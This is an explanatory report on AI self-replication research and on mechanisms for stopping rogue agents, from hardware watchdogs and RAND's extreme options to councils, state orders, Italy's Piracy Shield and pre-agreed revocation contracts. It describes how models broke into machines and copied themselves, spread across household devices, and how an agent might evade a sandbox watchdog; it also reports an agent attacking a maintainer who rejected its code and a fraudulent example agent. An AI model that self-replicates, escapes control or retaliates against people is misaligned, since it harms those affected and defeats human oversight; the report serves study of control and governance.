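In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute measured the separate skills an AI model would need to replicate itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 groups, which covered obtaining money and computers, copying a model's files, installing them elsewhere and keeping them running. They concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. The best model succeeded at least half the time in 15 of the 20 groups, given ten attempts at each task. Other researchers that year got a model to copy itself in 70% of trials, but they had given it access to the second machine.

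By May 2026, models could do the whole sequence, including the break-in. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told agents to break into a second computer, copy a model and its software there, and start it. A trial counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that fits on one data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of trials.

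Commercial models can't copy themselves this way because they have no access to their own files. The researchers had them install an open model instead, to see how their skill had changed.

| Model | Released | Trials that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
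| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These percentages exclude trials in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 trials, so it made a working copy in only 15% of all trials. Both companies have since released stronger models.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. Each copy attacked the next machine, and within 2 hours and 41 minutes the model had spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, at about 54 minutes per step. If every copy made another at that speed, one copy would become about 1,000 in nine hours.

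The agent could not have done this so easily on the real internet. The researchers had given each target one simple weakness, no other defences and an expensive chip, and had set up each machine so that the agent could find the next one. Nobody tried to stop it. In a more controlled test, a larger model succeeded in 19% of trials at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each step, about one chain in 1,000 would get through all three.

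Anthropic tested much cheaper targets in October. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examined whether models could spread across household devices such as Android television boxes, which make up most of the Kimwolf botnet. A small model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

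A larger open model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in a simplified network. According to Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), it reached all eight simulated devices in four of five runs. The devices had remote access switched on without a password, and the first one already had the necessary program. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that the tests left out some security steps. The tests are evidence of what a model can do once it finds an unprotected device, but they don't show how common such devices are.

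Spreading this way would be slow. Huxiu reports that a model running across 15 boxes costing $55 each produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. A 500-token reply would take 21 minutes at that rate, and setting up a new copy took between 71 and 150 hours. Two million such boxes would have only as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

A model split over 15 boxes also needs all of them online at once, unless it has spares. If each box is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online together only 46% of the time. Owners would often interrupt the model by unplugging or updating their boxes, even if they didn't know about it.

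Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The estimate uses a general index of ability, so a model could match GLM-5.2's score and still be worse at this task. They warn that such a program could not be shut off from a central point. Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), advises making devices harder to break into but also preparing for self-copying programs that are "here to stay".

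Developers' own rules, however, now give less weight to self-replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped it from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on whether a model can self-replicate.

### Stops built into the hardware

A program that can break out of its software restrictions may also be able to disable a stop command on the same machine. In September, NVIDIA (2026) published a design that puts the stop command on separate hardware. A program called OpenShell confines each agent to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine's main processor. A watchdog called Sentry runs on a second processor that handles the machine's network traffic. In NVIDIA's newest data-centre systems, the machine can reach the model only through this second processor.

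An agent that escaped from its sandbox and took over the main processor would still have to send its requests past Sentry, which could block them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform can quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox. *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (Uko, 2026) reports that the quarantine takes milliseconds and that more than 100 companies are involved in the platform.

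TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that the platform could have prevented a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The claim is plausible for an agent that broke out of a test environment, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in making it because it also sells the hardware.

The stopping time, in milliseconds, is counted only from when the watchdog detects a violation. The example agent might never trigger the watchdog, because it cheats customers with ordinary emails and payments that look the same on the network as an honest agent's.

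The platform is also a reference design, so it does nothing until a host buys the hardware and sets the rules. A company that wants to contain its own agents has good reason to do this, but a host that attracts customers by ignoring complaints does not. A television box has no second processor of this kind. Hardware stops are therefore most useful for keeping an agent from escaping.

### RAND's extreme options

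If an agent had spread across the world and threatened a catastrophe, governments might consider attacking the infrastructure it runs on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, examines three measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone. The country could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the internet worldwide, or release a specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue one.

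According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), RAND found none of them reliable because of large uncertainty about whether each would work, catastrophic collateral damage, and severe obstacles to carrying it out.

A shutdown of the internet illustrates all three. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks across nearly every country, and no single authority can switch them all off. Hospitals, banks and power companies would lose connections they depend on, and defenders could no longer use the internet to coordinate or send out security updates. An agent that used a commercial model would stall, but one with an open model on its own machine could keep running offline and reconnect when the network came back.

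An electromagnetic pulse would damage unprotected equipment over a huge area, but nobody can predict exactly which machines would survive, and a shielded data centre might outlast the hospitals around it. Other nuclear powers could mistake the nuclear explosions that produce the pulse for the start of a war. A tool AI would do less immediate damage, but it too would have to break into strangers' computers to remove the rogue program. It could disable the wrong programs, and its makers would need a dependable way to stop it afterwards.

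Governments would also have to establish who or what was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants acted as senior American officials advising the president after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as one of the main needs, because the right response to other countries depended on it.

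## Deciding who may order a stop

Switching off one server affects far fewer people than the measures RAND examined, but it can still ruin an honest business if the complaint was false. Someone has to decide which complaints justify a stop, but nobody has general authority to do so. Blycha and colleagues, summarising the Australian study by Reid and colleagues, note that it is unclear whether the law would protect anyone who triggered a system-wide halt.

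Some people want each verifier to decide. Others would give the decision to an elected council or the state, or settle it in contracts that the parties sign in advance.

### Leaving the decision to each verifier

The first draft of Ethereum's ERC-8004 specifies a "portable, censorship-resistant identifier" for every agent. Each shop can still refuse an agent, but its refusal doesn't bind other shops. Reid and colleagues call a similar arrangement polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate side by side and agents earn trust by voluntarily adopting shared standards.

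The best argument for letting each business decide for itself is that it limits the damage from a mistake. Suppose 100 shops each judge agents independently and wrongly refuse 2% of honest ones. An honest agent then loses two customers on average. If a single authority with the same error rate decides for everyone, the agent has a 2% chance of losing all 100. The average number of wrongful refusals is the same, but most businesses can survive the loss of two customers. A corrupt official or a hostile government also has no single office to pressure.

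Refusing to deal with an agent protects only people who can choose whether to deal with it. Shambaugh refused code from the agent MJ Rathbun, and it published an article attacking him for that. Shops could not have taken the article down by blocking the agent. And if the shops all import the same blocklist, an honest agent listed by mistake could still lose most of its customers.

### An elected council

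A small council can act within hours, as Arbitrum's did after hackers robbed the Binance exchange in October 2026. The council's members are publicly known, and voters can replace them.

Developers have to build a council's powers into a system before anyone needs them. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) shows how people could gradually lose the means to stop an agent on a blockchain. If the agent earns and spends its own money, its funder can no longer stop it by withholding payment. If a sealed processor holds its key, its operator loses control of the key. If it can also create successors with keys of their own, it can fund and copy itself, and no single operator can halt it. Each feature might seem acceptable alone, so the paper treats a mechanism for voting to pause the agent as a prerequisite for letting it earn money or copy itself.

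A council also needs a rule for how many members must sign. Suppose it has twelve members, and each can be reached within the hour with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least k of them is

P(k or more) = Σ C(12, j) × 0.7^j × 0.3^(12 − j), summed from j = k to 12,

where C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of twelve. This gives 49% for nine signatures and 88% for seven. These are upper limits, because some members may disagree. If each member reached has a 10% chance of refusing to sign, the chance of getting nine signatures falls to 29%.

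The lower threshold makes the council easier to capture. The table assumes that an attacker has a 10% chance per year of gaining control of each member's key. In the last column, five members work for the same company, and the attacker has already gained control of their keys by pressuring that company.

| Signatures needed | Chance of reaching enough members within an hour | Chance per year that an attacker controls enough keys | The same chance if the attacker already controls five |
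|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88% | 1 in 20,000 | 15% |
| 8 | 72% | 1 in 290,000 | 2.6% |
| 9 | 49% | 1 in 6 million | 0.3% |

If attacks on the members are independent, requiring seven signatures is about 300 times as risky as requiring nine, but the risk is still tiny. The last column is more worrying, because an attacker who already controls five members needs only two of the other seven to reach a threshold of seven. Lowering the threshold from nine to seven also weakens dissent, since blocking a decision then takes six members instead of four.

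The council could instead make its members easier to reach. If a duty rota raised each member's probability of being reachable to 0.9, nine signatures would be available 97% of the time. Alternatively, the council could let seven members order a 48-hour pause that ends automatically unless nine confirm it. Seven dishonest members could then do at most two days of damage, as long as the rules stop them from ordering the same pause again.

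The main objection to a council is that it has no power outside its own system. Arbitrum's council, for example, can't switch off a rented server. In addition, a council is elected by users of its system, but an agent may harm people who aren't users.

### Orders from the state

A state can compel a hosting company, a stablecoin issuer or a domain registrar to act, even if it never agreed to any rules about agents. He et al., who describe China's identity system, argue that other kinds of accountability can't replace legal accountability. Someone could observe every detail of a fraud committed by an anonymous agent and still have nobody to sue. In their view, accountability has legal force only when there is a reliable legal way to trace a harmful act to a specific person, and a legal process should control who may use it. A court can also hear both sides, order compensation and overturn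 an official's mistake.

Courts have upheld such orders against companies that only carry other people's traffic. Cloudflare runs a content delivery network, which stores copies of websites close to their visitors, and a public DNS service for looking up domain names. In July 2026, France's highest administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's challenge to an order to block Russian media outlets under EU sanctions. According to EU DisinfoLab (2026), the ruling establishes that authorities can enforce such sanctions against infrastructure providers through open-ended blocking orders.

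The strongest objection to letting a state order a stop is that officials will be tempted to act first and review the evidence later, because courts are slow and an agent can move its money in seconds. Italy has blocked websites this way since 2024.

### What Piracy Shield did to lawful websites

Italy's Piracy Shield blocks illegal streams of live football. A match lasts about two hours, so a court order that takes a week comes too late. Under a 2023 law, copyright holders enter the domain names and IP addresses of suspected streams on a platform run by AGCOM, the communications regulator, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Copyright holders upload evidence, but neither AGCOM nor the providers assess it before the block.

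In the system's first month, one request blocked a Cloudflare IP address and made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. On 19 October 2024, another request blocked a domain name that Google Drive and YouTube depend on. AGCOM lifted the block several hours later, but many DNS servers had stored the blocked result, so the disruption lasted into the next day.

AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocks. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, used a leaked copy and checked it against websites that show whether a particular name or address is blocked. By June 2025, 3,782 requests from copyright holders had led to blocks on 10,918 addresses and more than 42,000 names. The researchers found 510 other, lawful websites that relied on these addresses and names and that the system was blocking at the time, including those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. It had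 affected another 665 earlier. Domains stayed affected for about 320 days on average. The true number of lawful websites affected is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't classify many affected sites and their data didn't cover every domain.

Blocks on IP addresses caused 508 of the 510 current cases. Many websites can share one address, and hosting companies reassign addresses when customers leave. For example, a Portuguese hosting provider rented an address that was already blocked. When its emails didn't reach Italian customers, it asked for a different address, but it never learned the cause. The block affected 325 domains for 16 days.

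Italian providers were still blocking 98.6% of the addresses in June 2025. They had stopped blocking over half of the names, but Sommese and colleagues think this was mostly because the platform had reached its maximum number of entries. Slides from an IETF meeting list the lack of a clear expiry or review process among the system's faults. France's earlier system blocked streams only for a set time, after a regulator had verified the request. Sommese and colleagues suggest the time limit is probably why the French system drew fewer complaints.

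Many streamers moved, and 4,039 of the 6,630 blocked names with a usable history later pointed to at least one new address that wasn't on the list. TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* (2025) reports that acts of piracy in Italy fell 8% in 2024, while estimated losses from pirated live sport rose 23% to €350 million. These national figures can't isolate the effect of Piracy Shield, but they give little sign that it reduced the losses.

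Italy responded to the mistakes partly by expanding the system. In October 2024, lawmakers added a procedure for lifting blocks. The same amendment allowed blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for illegal activity, without defining the word, and extended the blocking duty to DNS services and virtual private networks anywhere in the world. The procedure was hard to use because the list was secret, so the owner of a blocked website might not know why visitors had disappeared. In 2025, AGCOM opened a site where people could check one name or address at a time. It also extended the system to films and television series that year.

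Cloudflare refused to join Italy's Piracy Shield. Writing for the company in *Standing up for the open Internet*, Nemeroff and Terrell argue that private businesses were deciding what Italians could see, without a judge or effective redress. They say the European Commission criticised the lack of oversight in June 2025, and that an Italian court ordered AGCOM in December to give Cloudflare its records on the blocking orders. AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14.25 million six days after the court order. According to Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance*, AGCOM said that a very large share of the blocked sites used Cloudflare's services. One of AGCOM's commissioners voted against the fine.

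A court in Rome dismissed all of Cloudflare's challenges in 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine*. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* reported in July that the company would appeal.

A similar system for agents could do less damage if it blocked keys instead of network addresses, because unrelated agents don't normally share a key. But a complaint could still name the wrong key, and an honest agent might lose nearly a year of business before anyone corrected the mistake.

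### Revocation agreed in advance

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which the parties agree on the conditions for a stop before anything goes wrong. Each agent is registered to an identified person or company, and software-enforceable contracts set out what the agent may do and what ends its authority. These triggers can include a breach of contract, a court ruling, an instruction from the responsible person, or the agent copying itself without registering the copy. The parties also agree how much notice the agent's side gets and how long it has to fix a breach. When a trigger takes effect, the system revokes the agent's credential and every credential derived from it, so its sub-agents lose their authority too.

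An AULA contract is attractive because everyone accepts the rules before knowing which side they will favour. The contract can also settle who pays for losses between the decision to revoke and the moment the agent's customers stop accepting it, which technical revocation leaves open. In common-law countries such as England and Australia, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound by deals the agent makes after the company revokes the agent's authority, if the customer acts in good faith and doesn't know about the revocation. The contract can state that customers count as informed once the system records the revocation.

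Notice periods can help a dishonest agent. If the example agent had 24 hours to fix a breach, it could use that time to collect more advance payments. The contract could prevent this by immediately narrowing the agent's permissions, for instance by banning advance payments, and revoking the rest only if the agent doesn't deliver.

But a contract binds only those who accept it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a determined operator can stay outside the system, and that people who haven't signed would still have to rely on ordinary law if an agent harmed them. An agent without an owner can't register, so AULA's members would refuse to deal with the example agent while other customers went on paying it. The proposal also leaves open how independent the registry must be of the companies that enforce the contracts. It has no formal threat model yet, and the team is still running simulations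 to measure how much harm it would prevent. A large platform could also use its bargaining power to demand a contract that lets it cut off any agent for any reason.

### False reports, stolen keys and political pressure

A business could file a false report to disable a competitor's agent. Suppose a false report suspends an honest agent that earns $100 a day for five days, so it loses $500. If half of that business goes to the competitor who filed the report, they gain $250. If investigators expose half of all false reports, the penalty has to exceed $500 to make lying unprofitable. The person reporting therefore has to be identifiable and have something to lose.

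Some laws already punish false reports. American copyright law makes people liable for damages if they knowingly make a false claim of infringement. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from people who often submit clearly unfounded ones. Italy makes copyright holders responsible for the accuracy of their Piracy Shield requests, but this is of little use to website owners who don't know who requested the block.

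Someone could also steal the key that authorises a stop. A thief with the auditor's revocation key could withdraw the credential of every agent the auditor had inspected. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that a named person sign each decision about a halted agent. If that person later loses their authority, the system rejects anything they sign afterwards. It still accepts their earlier signatures, but flags them, so one person's departure doesn't undo years of valid decisions.

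If a thief steals the key used to sign stop orders on Monday and the owner reports the theft on Tuesday, an order the thief signed on Monday would still count as valid. Someone should therefore review every order signed since the owner was last certain to have sole control of the key. The time of each signature also has to come from an independent clock, because a thief could otherwise backdate an order.

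Sommese and colleagues warn that a hostile country with access to Piracy Shield could use it to block critical national services. A list of protected addresses helps, but operators often don't know all the outside services they depend on. The system once blocked an address that Telecom Italia was using to show visitors the official blocking notice.

Political pressure is harder to detect because the resulting order can be formally valid. A government could describe a critic's agent as fraudulent, or pressure council members one at a time. According to He and colleagues, requiring two agencies to cooperate at least leaves a record in both. Those records help only if a court or someone else outside the government can see them. Where the government also controls the courts, a written procedure offers little protection.

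### What current law requires

*The Law of Stop* (2026) compares laws and voluntary frameworks by who may order a halt and what must stop. Some laws let a regulator order a company to stop providing a service. Voluntary frameworks generally leave the decision solely to the organisation running the AI system.

Stablecoin issuers in the United States have the clearest duties. The GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, requires them to be able to freeze coins and to obey lawful orders to do so. Such an order must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable precision, be open to review or appeal, and come from a court or an authorised federal agency, so a complaint from a cheated shop doesn't qualify.

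| | United States | European Union | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Must block the property of people under sanctions and, under the GENIUS Act, be able to carry out lawful freezing orders | Needs a licence and must redeem coins at face value; must freeze the funds of people under EU sanctions | Has no legal private market, because authorities treat cryptocurrency business as illegal |
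| Hosting company | Must obey court orders, but has no general duty to act on a private complaint of fraud | Must accept notices of illegal content and can become liable if it knows about such content and doesn't act promptly; must give the customer reasons for a removal | Must generally check customers' identities, stop prohibited content it discovers, keep records and report it |
| Agent operator | Has no general federal duty to provide an off switch; ordinary laws on fraud and computer intrusion apply | Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, must have people who can interrupt the system, and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous | If it offers generative AI to the public, must stop illegal output and restrict users who break the law |

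The Digital Services Act also lets authorities require a provider to report what it has done about an order. AGCOM gave Cloudflare seven days to report, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare faces €14.2 million fine from Italian regulator over piracy enforcement*. Cloudflare replied that it couldn't carry out the order because it had no access to the platform listing the names and addresses.

American courts may soon say more about what AI companies owe outsiders. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. They also mention presidential order 14409, which directs law enforcement to act against people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully.

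None of these laws clearly requires anyone to stop the example agent over an undelivered catalogue. It has no known operator, and writing catalogues would probably not make it high-risk under the AI Act. A European hosting company with proof that the agent's website contained fraudulent offers would have the strongest legal reason to act. An American one could still suspend the agent if its terms of service allow it, as most do.

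### A fair procedure for ordering a stop

The four approaches can each cover different cases. A shop can refuse an agent without anyone's permission, and a hosting company can enforce a contract its customer accepted. A council can control its own blockchain if users agreed to that in advance. When a stop would force an unwilling supplier to act, or affect people who never agreed to the rules, the order should come from a court or from a public authority whose decisions a court can review. Whoever gives the order should meet the same conditions.

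Stops that would do more harm if mistaken should require stronger evidence. Let W be the loss to an honest agent from a wrongful stop, and H the harm prevented by stopping a guilty one. A stop does more good than harm on average if the probability of guilt is above W ÷ (W + H). Suppose the example agent could take another $1,500 from customers this week, while a week's suspension would cost an honest agent $700. Suspension is then justified if the probability of guilt is above 32%. Deleting the agent's files would prevent the same loss this week, but it could destroy an honest business worth $20,000, which raises the threshold to 93%. A decision-maker with moderately strong evidence should therefore suspend the agent rather than delete its files.

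**Narrowest effective measure.** He et al. borrow a legal test of proportionality. One part of the test is whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the same purpose. French courts have applied similar reasoning to website blocking. A Paris court ordered Cloudflare to block pirated motor-racing streams by any effective means. Cloudflare blocked the sites in its content delivery network but not in its DNS service, and the broadcaster Canal+ asked for penalties of €50,000 per site per day. Van der Sar reports in *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France* that the court accepted Cloudflare's method. An order against an agent could likewise state the required result, such as no new advance payments, and let the supplier choose the least disruptive way to achieve it.

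**Automatic expiry.** Like a provisional blocklist entry, a first order might last seven days. The supplier's software should then end the stop automatically unless the authority has renewed it. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) found that some internet providers kept blocking two domain names after a German regulator had removed them from its blocklist.

The authority should publish each stop order, identifying the agent's key, the harmful act, the type of evidence, the person who approved the order and the expiry date. It could delay publication by a day or two if publishing sooner would warn the agent before an issuer froze its money.

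As with blocklists, someone who didn't approve the order should hear the appeal within the first seven days. An agent without a known operator could submit evidence signed with its key, such as a receipt for the catalogue.

Anyone who knowingly files a false report should pay for the damage it causes. A common fund should cover honest mistakes, because officials who had to pay for them personally might never order a stop. Suppose an authority issues 100 orders a month, 5% are wrong, and each wrongful order costs an honest agent $700. The fund would pay out $3,500 a month, so a charge of $35 per order would cover it. If the example agent turned out to be innocent, there would be no known person to pay, so the fund could hold the $700 until someone accepted legal responsibility for the agent.
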